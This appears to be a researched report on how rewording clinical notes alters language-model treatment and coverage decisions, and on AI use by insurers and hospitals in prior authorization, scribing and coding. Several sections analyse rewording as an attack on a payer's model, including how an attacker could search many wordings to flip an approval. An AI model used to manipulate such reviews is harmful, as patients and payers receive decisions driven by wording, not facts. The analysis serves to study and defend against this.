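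These tests keep the instructions and the model fixed, unlike the attacks in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which altered the instructions or the training data and left the patient's note unchanged.

### Chance, close calls and deliberate search

A large language model normally picks each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much. At 0 the model takes the likeliest word every time, and higher settings allow more variety. The same model can therefore give two different answers to a note that nobody has edited. A careful test measures this variation first and subtracts it:

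effect of wording = share of answers that change after the edit − share that change when the model reads the original again

If 17 of 100 answers change after an edit and 10 change on a second reading of the original, the wording accounts for 7.

Setting the temperature to 0 hides this uncertainty without removing it. A model that only slightly favours "approve" will answer "approve" every time, and almost any edit may change that answer. If edits affect only such close cases, they should change answers in both directions. A shift mostly in one direction is better evidence that the words themselves affect the decision, and a provider would need such a shift to profit from the edits.

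In the studies from this period that tested rewording, researchers applied a fixed set of edits and counted the changes. An attacker would try several wordings and keep the best. If each of k wordings had an independent chance p of changing the answer, then

chance that at least one works = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 5 percent and 20 attempts, this comes to 64 percent. The real figure would be lower, because the model may give the same answer to a clear-cut case whatever the wording. Still, the average effect of a fixed edit understates what a persistent attacker could achieve if the attacker can see the model's answers.

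### Brand names for generic names

A drug's generic and brand names are about as close to exact synonyms as medical terms get. In *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) replaced generic names such as ibuprofen with brand names such as Advil in 726 multiple-choice exam questions. Automatic matching of generic and brand names produced many bad pairs, including brands for animals and brands that combine two drugs. After several rounds of checking, partly by doctors, 525 pairs remained.

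Accuracy fell by about 4 percent on average. GPT-4o dropped from 90.4 to 87.4 percent and Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, from 76.6 to 69.7 percent. The larger models matched brand names to generic names more than 97 percent of the time when asked directly, so ignorance of the names doesn't explain the drop.

Gallifant and colleagues suspected that the models had memorised exam questions. One public collection of training text contained 99 percent of the test questions from one exam and 34 percent of those from the other. This evidence is indirect, and accuracy fell less on the exam with the greater overlap, perhaps because a model can still recognise a memorised question after one name has changed.

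Later work points to another possible cause. Generic names often end in a syllable that marks the drug's class, such as "-cillin" for a family of antibiotics. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) attached real endings to meaningless stems and asked ten models, including Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5-mini, about the invented names. The models often described a made-up drug such as "dimicillin" as if it belonged to the class. The team also studied real drugs in Olmo 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2. According to Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026), the model showed little sign of drug-specific knowledge for 51 to 59 percent of the drugs and seemed to rely on the ending for another 12 to 18 percent. Many brand names lack these endings, so replacing a generic name with a brand name could remove the clue a model was using. This link is an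 inference, because Mo and colleagues did not study brand names.

Replacing a drug's generic name with its brand name may correctly change a coverage decision, because many payers cover the generic but refuse the brand.

### Slang, capitals and stray spaces

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) moved from exam questions to the kind of message a patient might send. In *The Medium is the Message*, they took about 200 cases, some from a Reddit forum and some that GPT-4 had written about cancer patients, and made nine versions of each. Some edits changed or removed the patient's gender, some made the language more uncertain or colourful, and the rest added typos, spaces or exclamation marks, or changed the capitalisation.

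Four models, including GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B, answered each message three times at a temperature of 0.7. A smaller model recorded whether each reply told the patient to manage at home, to see a clinician, or to have a test or referral. The team compared how often this advice changed after an edit with how often it changed when the models were given the original message again. The table gives the increase over that baseline, in percentage points, for six of the nine edits. The last column counts patients whom a model switched to home care although doctors had judged that they needed more.

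| Edit | Home-care advice changed | Visit advice changed | Test or referral advice changed | Wrongly moved to home care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 5.1 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3.1 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 2.9 |

Extra spaces don't alter a message's meaning, but they changed the home-care advice for about one message in sixteen, in addition to the changes that happened by chance. Changing the tone had a larger effect than changing the formatting.

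MIT's news report, Zewe's *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, describes a 7 to 9 percent rise in suggestions that patients manage at home, but in the study that figure counts changes in both directions, and the shift towards home care was about 5 points. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues also warn against expecting a given edit to change answers in a given direction. Overall accuracy on these messages hardly changed, so some answers must have improved while others got worse. A provider could not have relied on such edits to get an approval.

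The tone edits are the hardest to interpret because a language model wrote them, and a more dramatic message may seem to describe a worse illness. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), a collection of 800 clinical texts for comparing people with models, includes the instructions for similar edits. Unlike the instructions for changing gender, those for uncertain and colourful language don't forbid other changes.

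*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same laboratory, addressed this by collecting 7,356 judgements from ten physicians. Three physicians judged each text, and none saw two versions of the same case. On the original texts, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority 91.7 percent of the time, slightly more often than individual physicians did. Its agreement fell by 10 percentage points when the texts used colourful language.

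The team then kept only the cases in which the physicians' majority decision was the same before and after the edit. This should exclude edits that changed the illness in a way that mattered for the decision. The table shows the change in accuracy on these cases, in percentage points, averaged over four edits to gender and tone. The last column also includes the home-care question.

| Model | Visit | Test or referral | All three questions |
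|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −6.0 | −2.6 | −3.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −2.5 | −3.4 | −3.5 |
| MedGemma-27B | −0.2 | +0.1 | −1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −16.3 | −15.6 | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −12.5 | −19.5 | −14.2 |

The physicians' accuracy changed by less than one point, but this is weak evidence because the selection had removed cases in which most of them changed their decision. The main finding is that the models lost accuracy. Stronger models lost less, though MedGemma, a medical model from Google, was the steadiest of the five despite being among the least accurate to begin with. The team also concedes that an unchanged yes-or-no decision doesn't prove that two texts are clinically equivalent.

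The errors in the follow-up differed in direction from those in the 2025 study, where edits had moved patients towards less care. In the follow-up, the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and the edits often made this worse. The two studies used different models and partly different cases, and a provider can't use their results to predict whether a change of tone will lead a model to recommend more care or less.

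### Averages that hide changed answers

Joshi (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, reached a more reassuring result after testing a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, a small medical model of the older type. The tasks were to judge the emotion in tweets, identify the condition in a medical abstract and answer questions about a medical note. The edits were typos, deleted words and homophones, such as "decease" for "disease", each at three levels of severity.

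Performance improved or fell by less than 5 percent in 151 of 270 combinations of model, task and edit. It fell by more than half in 15 combinations, and 12 of those involved the GPT model. Deleting words reduced performance the most, as expected, since it removes information. On questions about notes, the task closest to a payer's work, the GPT model's performance held steady or improved in 26 of 27 combinations, and the Llama model's did so in 21.

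These figures are averages over many texts, so they can stay the same while individual answers change. If 50 of 1,000 answers go from right to wrong and another 50 go from wrong to right, accuracy is unchanged, but 100 patients have received a different answer. For the questions about notes, the measure was also coarse. It counted the words that a model's reply shared with a reference answer, and a reply that reverses one fact can still share nearly all of them. The results of Joshi and of the MIT group are therefore compatible, since careless spelling may barely lower a model's average performance and still change the outcome for some patients. None of the edits replaced a term with a synonym, so the study doesn't show how the models would respond to deliberate term substitution.

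### "Insisting" that the pain is still a 10

*Artificial Intolerance*, by Huang, Zhou and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University (May 2026), reports the most relevant experiment for clinical notes. It studied stigmatizing language, or wording that casts the patient in a bad light, which doctors often use without intending to. The team distinguished three types: doubt, which questions the patient's account; blame, which attributes failed treatment to the patient's character; and maligning, which uses stereotypes or insults.

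Clinical experts wrote a neutral note for each of four invented patients. One had sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that causes attacks of severe pain. The others had obesity with knee pain, cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) and suspected fibromyalgia, a condition of widespread pain that no laboratory test can confirm. The experts then prepared 21 substitutions for each note, seven of each type, and left the vital signs and laboratory results unchanged. These pairs are typical.

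| Type | Neutral note | Stigmatizing note |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt | "still has 10/10 pain" | "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'" |
| Blame | Has had difficulty getting to the pharmacy for his diuretics | Is "noncompliant" because of "trouble" getting there |
| Maligning | Has 8 to 10 pain crises a year that usually need opioids | "is narcotic dependent and in our ED frequently" |

Each note had 15 versions. One was neutral, nine contained one, four or seven substitutions of a single type, and five drew one, four, seven, 14 or all 21 substitutions from a mix of types. The researchers also varied the patient's details, such as name, age, gender and race, in 128 combinations. That made 1,920 queries per model for each condition, or 69,120 in total across nine models. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and open models such as DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen-3.5.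 All ran at a temperature of 0. The researchers turned off reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, or set it to the minimum if they could not turn it off.

Each model chose one of four treatments. For the patient with knee pain, continuing the current plan scored 0, an MRI scan or a referral to a surgeon scored 50, and both together scored 100. The measure of bias was a difference:

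change in score = average score with stigmatizing wording − average score with the neutral note

If a model orders the scan alone for every version of the neutral patient but continues the current plan for half of the stigmatized versions, its average falls from 50 to 25, a change of −25.

Stigmatizing sentences moved all nine models towards less intensive treatment. A single sentence produced a statistically significant change, and the treatment scores kept falling as the number rose to seven. Expressions of doubt lowered the scores most. The fibromyalgia patient lost the most care, followed by the patients with obesity, cirrhosis and sickle cell disease. Huang and colleagues suggest that because fibromyalgia has no objective test, a model must rely mostly on the patient's account, which doubt undermines. Qwen and DeepSeek changed their decisions most, and GLM-5.0, another Chinese model,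 changed them least. The wording had a far larger effect than the patient's name, age, gender or race.

The study presents the sizes of these effects in charts rather than tables, so it is better evidence for their direction and ranking than for a comparison with the MIT percentages. The direction matters more. The MIT edits changed answers without a dependable pattern, but in this study every model shifted the same way and shifted further as the dose increased, which chance changes in borderline cases would not produce.

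The experiment used only four notes, and the 128 variants of each describe the same illness, so the significance tests support the effect for these invented patients but can't establish how often it would occur among real ones. The scores measure how intensive the treatment was, not whether it was right. An MRI and a surgical referral may be premature for some knees, and no doctors answered the same questions for comparison. Earlier experiments cited by Huang and colleagues found that stigmatizing notes lead human doctors to treat less aggressively, so a payer's nurse might react the same way as the model.

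The team also had each model fill in a ten-item questionnaire about attitudes to patients, which researchers had developed for clinicians. Scores fell sharply for all nine models in all four conditions. Ordinary reading comprehension explains part of that fall. One item covers how likely the patient is to ignore medical advice, and a reader who has just learned that the patient is "noncompliant" should rate that as more likely.

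### Longer reasoning and a cleaner note

Huang and colleagues tried two remedies that need no retraining, using the model that had shown the largest bias for each condition. The first was to turn the model's reasoning up to its highest setting, which reduced the loss of care but did not remove it. The benefit shrank as the number of stigmatizing phrases grew, and for Gemini on the cirrhosis note it almost vanished at the highest phrase counts.

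In the second remedy, the model rewrote the note in neutral language before making its decision. The instructions defined the three types of stigmatizing language and required the model to keep every clinically relevant fact and add nothing. Rewriting worked less well than reasoning. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble identifying stigmatizing language even though it influences them.

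Another explanation is that some substitutions had changed the facts, and a faithful rewriting would have preserved those changes. A model told to keep all clinical information cannot turn "poorly compliant" back into a missed refill after a house move, because the stigmatizing note doesn't link the two.

Reasoning was off or minimal in the main runs, so a payer that lets its model reason at length might see a smaller effect than the main results suggest. The runs with more reasoning covered only four of the 36 pairings of model and condition, each chosen because the bias there was large, so the size of any reduction is unknown for the other 32.

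### When a loaded word carries a fact

A sceptic could say the models were right to react, because words such as "claims" and "noncompliant" sometimes carry information. A doctor who writes that a patient "claims" to have stopped drinking may have a reason for doubt, and a patient who doesn't take his medicine may need a different plan.

The published notes partly support this objection. Every vital sign and laboratory value is the same in both versions, but other facts differ. The neutral sickle cell patient "sometimes" needs more oxycodone than his doctor prescribed, while the stigmatized one "frequently overuses" it. In the knee note, discomfort limits the patient's movement in one version, and in the other he makes a "poor effort", which is a different finding from the same examination. The cirrhosis patient has questions about vaccines in one note and is sceptical of them in the other.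 "Narcotic dependent" is a larger change, because opioid dependence is a diagnosis with its own ICD-10-CM code. If the neutral version is accurate, several of these substitutions are false, and at least one could also change the billing.

The objection does not apply to other pairs. A patient who "still has 10/10 pain" and one who "is insisting" on it have reported the same thing, and the second wording adds only the writer's attitude. Expressions of doubt also lowered treatment scores more than the other types did, although some of them alter findings too. The single-sentence result is harder to judge because it depends on which sentence the test used. A stronger design would use the MIT group's method and keep only substitutions that do not change the decision of a panel of doctors.

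A model that trusts a damaging word may also be taking the record seriously, as developers want it to. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) describes a test in which 20 models accepted errors more often from realistic discharge notes than from social media posts. The test concerned false statements, not rewording, but it suggests that models give more weight to whatever is written in a note that looks official.

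Real notes often contain stigmatizing terms, but only a few at a time. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, searched 66,297 sections of outpatient notes at the University of California, Irvine, for 251 terms from published lists. Software had drafted each section from a recording of the visit, and a clinician then edited it. At least one term appeared in 21.4 percent of the drafts and 24.0 percent of the edited versions, so the clinicians added more of this language than they removed. The words they added most often included "states", "apparently" and "declined".

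Those percentages overstate the problem. The most common term in the finished notes was "control", with 28 percent of all mentions, and doctors constantly use it in phrases such as "blood pressure control". "Failure" was also near the top, and in many notes it must refer to heart or kidney failure. A plainly loaded word like "refused" occurred only 167 times. Sections that contained any listed term had a median of about one per 200 words, whereas Huang and colleagues put up to 21 into notes not much longer than 200 words. Their result for one sentence is therefore more relevant to ordinary practice than their result for 21.

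### From treatment advice to a coverage decision

None of these experiments involved a payer. The models in the Johns Hopkins study answered as clinicians choosing a treatment, and those in the MIT studies advised patients or made triage decisions. A model that reviews prior authorization requests has a different task, which is to compare the record with written criteria. Tests of claim decisions began to appear in 2026. Applying the earlier results to coverage is an inference, and there are reasons to expect either a smaller or a larger effect.

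The effect could be smaller with a checklist because tone has less influence on the answers. If the only question is whether the patient's body mass index is at least 40, it makes no difference whether the note calls him angry.

The effect of wording could be larger where a criterion depends on the patient's own account. The patient with knee pain wants an MRI scan, and the neutral note records that he has followed his physical therapy programme for six weeks. In the other version, he "insists that he has". Under a guideline that requires six weeks of such treatment, the first wording meets the criterion, while the second gives a reviewer reason to doubt that he did the therapy. The patient with fibromyalgia wants pregabalin, and many payers will pay for a second drug only after a cheaper one has failed. The neutral note documents such a failure by recording that he stopped taking duloxetine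 because it did not help. The stigmatizing note describes him as noncompliant with duloxetine, which a reviewer could take to mean that he never gave it a proper trial.

In a system like Anterior's, which never recommends a denial, the likely harm would be delay. The harm could be greater if a payer's software refuses requests without human review.

Doctors who avoid such language would have a legitimate advantage. A provider could run every note through a tool like the one Huang and colleagues used, remove the expressions of doubt and send the payer a record in which every fact is true. If the payer's model then approved more requests, the provider would have changed the outcome just by rewording the notes without changing their meaning, and patients would have received care they might otherwise have been denied because of a doctor's wording. The payer could run the same tool on incoming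 notes to reduce the effect of the writer's tone. In the Johns Hopkins tests, however, the tool did not work well enough for either side to rely on it.

The payer also writes the model's prompt, and Reuters notes that the phrasing of a prompt can affect how reliable a model's medical advice is. A payer could therefore change its approval rate by rewording the prompt.

All of these results concern models released by early 2026, and the MIT follow-up used models from 2024 and 2025. Published rewording tests do not appear to cover models released since mid-2026. The closest recent evidence concerns advertisements added to a case, which a payer can filter out much more easily than a doctor's choice of verb. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, November 2026) reports a test of 12 models on 33 cases written by physicians. When a clearly labelled advertisement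 for a drug accompanied the case, the share of answers that chose that drug rose from 35 to 47.6 percent.

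## 2025 and 2026: AI on both sides of the claim

The experiments on large language models did not test any payer's system, so their importance for coverage depends on how much payers now rely on software to read notes and on who writes those notes. By 2026, hospitals were using AI to draft notes, pick codes from them and argue with insurers about them. Insurers blame these tools for nearly a billion dollars of extra spending. But that spending came from additional diagnosis codes, and hospitals could collect the money without any model misreading a note.

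### Insurers' use of AI

In 2024 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents state insurance regulators, surveyed 93 health insurers in 16 states. Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, report that 84 percent of them used AI for some purpose. Fewer used it for work closer to coverage. Thirty-seven percent used it for prior authorization, 44 percent for processing claims and 56 percent for utilization management, the general term for an insurer's checks on whether care is necessary. Only 12 percent used it in denying prior authorization requests, according to Insurance Business' *Cuban-Andreessen AI spat puts health insurers' use of AI in the spotlight*.

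*Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (Kansas Legislative Research Department, 2026) gives higher figures from the same survey, 68 percent for approving prior authorizations and 71 percent for utilization management. Those figures include companies that were only exploring the use of AI, and they cover only sellers of individual major medical insurance.

The share of insurers that use AI is a poor guide to the share of decisions that involve it. An insurer counts once whether its model reads every request or sorts one category of scans, and "AI" can mean a language model that reads notes or a program that checks codes and dates. Mello and colleagues say there is little concrete evidence on how these tools are used or how well they work. They add that fewer than a quarter of insurers tell providers when they have used AI, so a doctor often can't know whether a model has read the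 note.

### Clinician review of denials

Many plans are legally required to have a medical professional review every denial, and some states have added rules about software. In a presentation to state insurance legislators, Carroll (2025) cites California's SB 1120, a 2024 law that bars AI tools from replacing a provider's individual judgement in these reviews.

Mello and colleagues doubt that the reviews are always thorough. A model may assemble the evidence and summarise the file before the reviewer opens it, which can suggest an answer. If the reviewer relies on the summary, a loaded phrase in the note could affect the decision without the reviewer reading that phrase.

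These laws protect patients from wrongful refusals, so payers can still let software approve requests on its own. Mello and colleagues want insurers to attest that they use AI only to approve straightforward requests, and that a professional who has not seen an AI summary assesses the complex ones. This would be safer for patients, but software would make the final decision on approvals. A provider would gain from misleading the software into approving a request, and the payer would have to audit a sample of approvals to notice.

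### Medicare's WISeR pilot

WISeR, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, brought AI-assisted review to traditional Medicare in January 2026. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, reports that it covers 13 services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies review the requests for CMS and, under the design that CMS announced in 2025, earn a share of the spending they prevent. That payment arrangement makes another part of the design more important than usual, the rule that only a licensed clinician may decide that a request fails Medicare's criteria.

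One of the 13 services is an epidural injection for back pain. Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma, had driven two and a half hours for one every quarter for several years. In February he learned on arrival that he now needed approval, and he had to return about a month later for the injection. His clinic then asked him to come in a third time, which he described as a visit "just to fill out a piece of paper" about how he felt. He hasn't gone. His pain and the treatment had not changed, but he now needed written documentation.

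The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued for records of the programme in March and published about 1,000 pages of them on 8 September, including contracts, internal status reports and providers' complaints. In *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) writes for EFF that the records show widespread delays and denials, "operational chaos" and reports of harm to patients. EFF is a critic of the programme and a party to the lawsuit, and the complaints come from the providers with most reason to be unhappy. The status reports are harder to dismiss because they come from inside the programme.

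A request can be denied because a form is missing, the criterion is strict, or the patient doesn't need the service, so even a high denial rate would not prove that the software had misread anyone's notes. To find misreadings, someone would have to compare the denied files with the criteria, as the nurses did in Anterior's study.

In its defence, the government says that these services are prone to fraud or misuse, and that checking them first saves money and protects patients from unsafe or unneeded care. The claim about savings has some support. *Administrative AI* (2026), Peterson Health Technology Institute's report on a workshop of insurers, hospitals, investors and federal officials, cites estimates that prior authorization reduces medical and drug spending by as much as 5 percent. Those estimates are for prior authorization in general, which insurers ran for decades using nurses and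 fax machines rather than AI.

### Software that writes the notes

The most common AI tool on the provider's side is the ambient scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the note. Coding software then scans the note, lab results and older records for conditions the hospital could add to the claim. In a recent survey of large health systems cited by the Peterson Health Technology Institute, every respondent had adopted AI for documentation. Other tools draft the argument that a treatment is necessary, fill in the payer's form and write the appeal if the payer refuses.

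Hospitals and insurers both expect AI to save them money. The Daily Herald's *US insurers and hospitals turn to new AI for age-old battle* reports that HCA, the largest listed hospital chain in the United States, expected AI to save it about $400 million in 2026, while the insurer Humana expected to save more than $100 million over a few years. But using AI on both sides may create more work. Participants in the Peterson workshop described "bot wars", in which automated messages multiply the exchanges over a single request. Each round of a prior authorization costs the plan an estimated $40 to $50 and the provider $20 to $30. The institute found no evidence yet that AI had lowered the average cost per claim after including the price of the software.

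Scribes also bring in revenue. Doctors bill an office visit at one of five levels, based on how complex the decisions are or how much time the visit takes, and a fuller note can support a higher level. After one health system in the Peterson report introduced a scribe, level 5 visits rose by 5 percent and level 4 visits by 7 percent, an increase worth $1,004 per provider per month. That figure comes from a study linked to the scribe's vendor. Advisory Board (2026) cites a study at the University of California, San Francisco, in which scribe users brought in about $3,000 more a year, a quarter of the vendor-linked amount. Part of these gains can come from seeing more patients.

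### The Blue Cross estimate

The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA) represents 31 insurers that cover more than 100 million people. On 24 September 2026 it published an estimate of what hospitals' AI tools had cost these insurers. Niasse (2026), in *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*, reports that more intensive billing for hospital stays added $942 million over 2024 and 2025 compared with 2023. Secondary diagnoses (conditions other than the main reason for the stay) accounted for $653 million, or 69 percent. The total is less than $10 per member over the two years.

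BCBSA mainly argues that diagnoses rose but treatment did not. Among patients having major bowel surgery, recorded cases of partial blockage rose by 55 percent between early 2023 and late 2025, and cases of excess acid in the body rose by 33 percent. More of these patients were diagnosed with anaemia, a shortage of healthy red blood cells, but hospitals gave no more blood transfusions. Luke Chalker of BCBSA concluded that AI was finding "more billable conditions, not sicker patients".

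The evidence for AI's role is the weaker part of that conclusion. Claims don't record whether software suggested a code, so the evidence is limited to timing and vendors' descriptions of their products. Razia Hashmi, BCBSA's vice president of clinical affairs, qualified the headline figure, saying that there may be "an element of correct coding" but that technology-enabled upcoding was more likely (Muoio, 2026, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*).

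An earlier analysis for BCBSA, from March, sets out a method in more detail, although its design differs from that of the September study. Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, examined hospital claims from April 2022 to March 2025. They called a stay complex if its payment group included a complication, and estimated the cost of the change as

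added cost = actual cost in 2024–25 − cost of the same stays at the 2022–23 share of complex cases

If complex stays cost $15,000 and ordinary ones $10,000, raising the complex share of 1,000 stays from 50 to 55 percent adds 50 × $5,000, or $250,000. The result is the same whether the extra 50 patients were sicker or only had longer lists of codes, so Wennberg and colleagues needed separate evidence on treatment.

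They looked for it in maternity wards, where hospitals were increasingly coding anaemia from blood loss after delivery. The table compares hospitals where use of that code grew by more than 30 percent with the rest. The figures are shares of maternity stays.

| Hospitals | Anaemia coded, 2022 | Anaemia coded, 2025 | Transfusion, 2022 | Transfusion, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth in the code | 4.0% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
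| Other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Coded anaemia tripled at the fast-growth hospitals, while transfusions rose by only 0.4 points. However, these hospitals began with about half the coded rate of the others. Nearly half of their increase brought them level with the other hospitals, which is consistent with better records at hospitals that had under-reported the condition. The rest took them well above the others and is harder to explain by better records.

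Transfusion is also a crude test. RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective* notes that the analysis assumes a patient with this code should have received a transfusion. Under the official coding guidelines, a secondary diagnosis counts if clinicians evaluated, monitored or treated it, or if it lengthened the stay. A woman with mild anaemia who has repeat blood tests and takes iron tablets can meet that rule without a transfusion.

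The strongest evidence of wrong codes is a Blue Cross plan's audit of maternity charts at one hospital system, where use of the anaemia code had risen from 2.9 to 23.5 percent of maternity stays in two years. Fewer than 20 percent of the audited cases met established clinical criteria for the condition. If those cases were typical, fewer than 5 percent of the system's maternity patients had the anaemia by those criteria, which is close to the 2.9 percent coded at the start. The plan chose an extreme outlier and used its own doctor, so the result can't be extended to other hospitals.

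The trend also began before the AI tools. Wennberg and colleagues cite federal findings that high-severity hospital billing rose steadily from 2014 to 2019, when humans did most of the coding. HFMA (2026) gives the March study's total as $2.3 billion over three years, most of it for outpatient care, and reports a provider expert's view that the rise reflects more accurate documentation. Digital Health Insights calls the link to AI suggestive but "not definitive".

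### The hospitals' reply

The American Hospital Association (AHA) had already answered the general charge in August. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026) calls claims about AI and coding "unsubstantiated" and attributes the rise to sicker patients. The AHA says the population is ageing, chronic disease is more common, and simpler cases have moved to outpatient clinics, leaving hospitals with the harder ones. It also points out that coding guidelines have changed and that hospitals are legally required to code correctly.

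The American Hospital Association (AHA) cites a rise of about 5 percent in hospitals' case-mix index between 2019 and 2024 as evidence that patients are sicker. The index is the average relative weight of a hospital's stays. It also rises if hospitals add codes without any change in their patients, so it can't settle the dispute. The AHA's own *Two Health System AI Pilots Detail Results in Note-Taking and Chart Reviews* describes a health system whose index rose after it used AI to review patient records.

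Ageing is a poor explanation for the maternity figures, because it could not triple the rate of anaemia among women giving birth at some hospitals within three years while the rate elsewhere barely changed. The movement of simple cases to clinics better explains the figures for hospital care in general, and inpatient claims data alone would not show it.

The AHA has a stronger argument when it accuses insurers of describing their members as sicker for risk scores but healthier when a hospital sends a bill. It cites a 2025 estimate by the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to Medicare Advantage plans. That is a good reason to distrust insurers' motives, but it is not evidence about whether a particular hospital's codes are right.

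Vendors reply that their tools correct years of under-documentation (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*).

### Evidence from outside the two camps

*Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing*, by the health care analytics company Trilliant Health, looks at outpatient visits instead of hospital stays. It follows six large health systems that had publicly announced the use of AI scribes. The table gives the share of visits each system billed at level 4 or 5.

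| System | Established patients, 2018 | Established patients, 2024 | New patients, 2018 | New patients, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 59.8% | 67.2% | 51.3% | 64.8% |
| B | 40.9% | 52.7% | 42.9% | 57.6% |
| C | 65.3% | 72.9% | 60.5% | 80.0% |
| D | 50.4% | 60.2% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| E | 56.6% | 64.6% | 47.5% | 67.0% |
| F | 47.8% | 57.7% | 43.7% | 60.2% |

All six systems showed an increase, but the study has no comparison group of systems without scribes. It also starts years before most hospitals had such tools, and in 2021 new billing rules changed how doctors choose a level. For a rough comparison, in an earlier Trilliant analysis of physician offices generally, the share of level 4 visits by established patients rose from 38.5 to 45.0 percent between 2018 and 2023. That rise of 6.5 points is not far below the 7 to 12 points at the six systems, even though it covers only one level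 and one year less. Much of the increase at the six systems therefore probably had causes other than scribes.

Trilliant Health concludes that the causes are "not clearly understood" and that fraud is unlikely, because such a uniform shift would require a conspiracy among vendors or among doctors at unrelated systems. But many hospitals would shift together without a conspiracy if a few companies supply most of the scribes and each product suggests the higher level in doubtful cases.

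The Peterson workshop's report states more firmly, though on weaker evidence, that providers' use of AI is increasing billing intensity and medical spending. Participants spoke anonymously, and insurers described an immediate rise when hospitals started using the tools. Caroline Pearson, who runs the institute, told Advisory Board that investors, insurers and providers all agreed in private that scribes increase coding intensity, but she told Axios that good data for 2025 did not yet exist. The providers' admission carries some weight because it is against their interest, but it leaves open whether patients' conditions justified the higher bills.

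### Automatic downcoding

Insurers have begun to respond by paying less. *Payers Blame Aggressive Coding as the AI War Escalates* (Gale, 2025) reports that Elevance Health and Centene complained to investors in 2025 about aggressive coding. Some insurers now use algorithms to find high-level visits that look unjustified and pay for them at a lower level. Cigna, for example, announced that from October 2025 it would pay for some level 4 and 5 visits at one level lower if the claim did not seem to support the billed level. Doctors who disagreed could send records and ask for the difference.

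The AHA objects that such programmes often cut payment without anyone reading the medical record, and that insurers frequently reverse the cut on appeal. Trilliant Health puts the gap between neighbouring levels at perhaps $10 to $40 per visit. An appeal may cost more than that, so a doctor may accept a wrong reduction.

The Peterson Health Technology Institute describes another method, comparing a doctor's billing levels with those of peers who have similar patients. This would flag a doctor whose scribe records work that earlier notes left out as readily as one whose scribe exaggerates. Broad cuts also harm doctors who have no AI scribe and whose billing never rose. These doctors tend to work in small, rural or independent practices. Several insurers have paused or withdrawn their policies after opposition from providers and state regulators. Legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced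 bills in 2026 to restrict AI-enabled downcoding.

Whether wording can affect these programmes depends on what their algorithms read. A synonym in the note can't affect an algorithm that sees only the claim. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts checks whether the documentation supports the billed level, according to DistilINFO's *Overview of New Claims Review Policy*. If an insurer gave that job to a language model, the wording of the note would matter. Replacing crude payment cuts with a review of the record would be fairer to honest doctors, but it would also make the insurer more vulnerable to a wording attack.

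### Four ways to get the same code

A hospital's maternity claim can end up with an additional anaemia code for several reasons. In this invented example, every row except the last results in the same new code.

| Change | What happens to the record | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| More complete documentation | The doctor used to monitor the anaemia without writing it down, and now records it | Blood tests and the recording of the visit support the new entry |
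| Code-changing rewording | "Low haemoglobin after delivery" becomes "acute blood loss anaemia", and the patient has that condition | Earlier drafts show the change, and blood tests support it |
| False statement | The note gives the same diagnosis to a patient whose blood loss and haemoglobin were normal | Blood tests contradict the note |
| Meaning-preserving rewording | "Acute blood loss anaemia" becomes "acute posthemorrhagic anaemia" | The code stays the same, and only a payer's model could react |

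BCBSA and Trilliant Health measured totals across many claims, which mix these causes with real changes in patients' health:

rise in coded cases = sicker patients + fuller records + code-changing rewording + false statements

Claims data give the left side of this equation. Treatment data can help estimate how many patients were sicker, but we cannot use a flat transfusion rate to divide the remainder among the other three terms. Chalker's phrase "more billable conditions" fits all of them, since even a real illness that software finds for the first time is a billable condition.

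The chart audit comes closer because it checked the codes against the patients' records. But a diagnosis that fails the insurer's criteria isn't always false, because doctors can disagree about the threshold for diagnosing anaemia, as they do for sepsis. The audit also could not show whether a person or a program first proposed the diagnosis.

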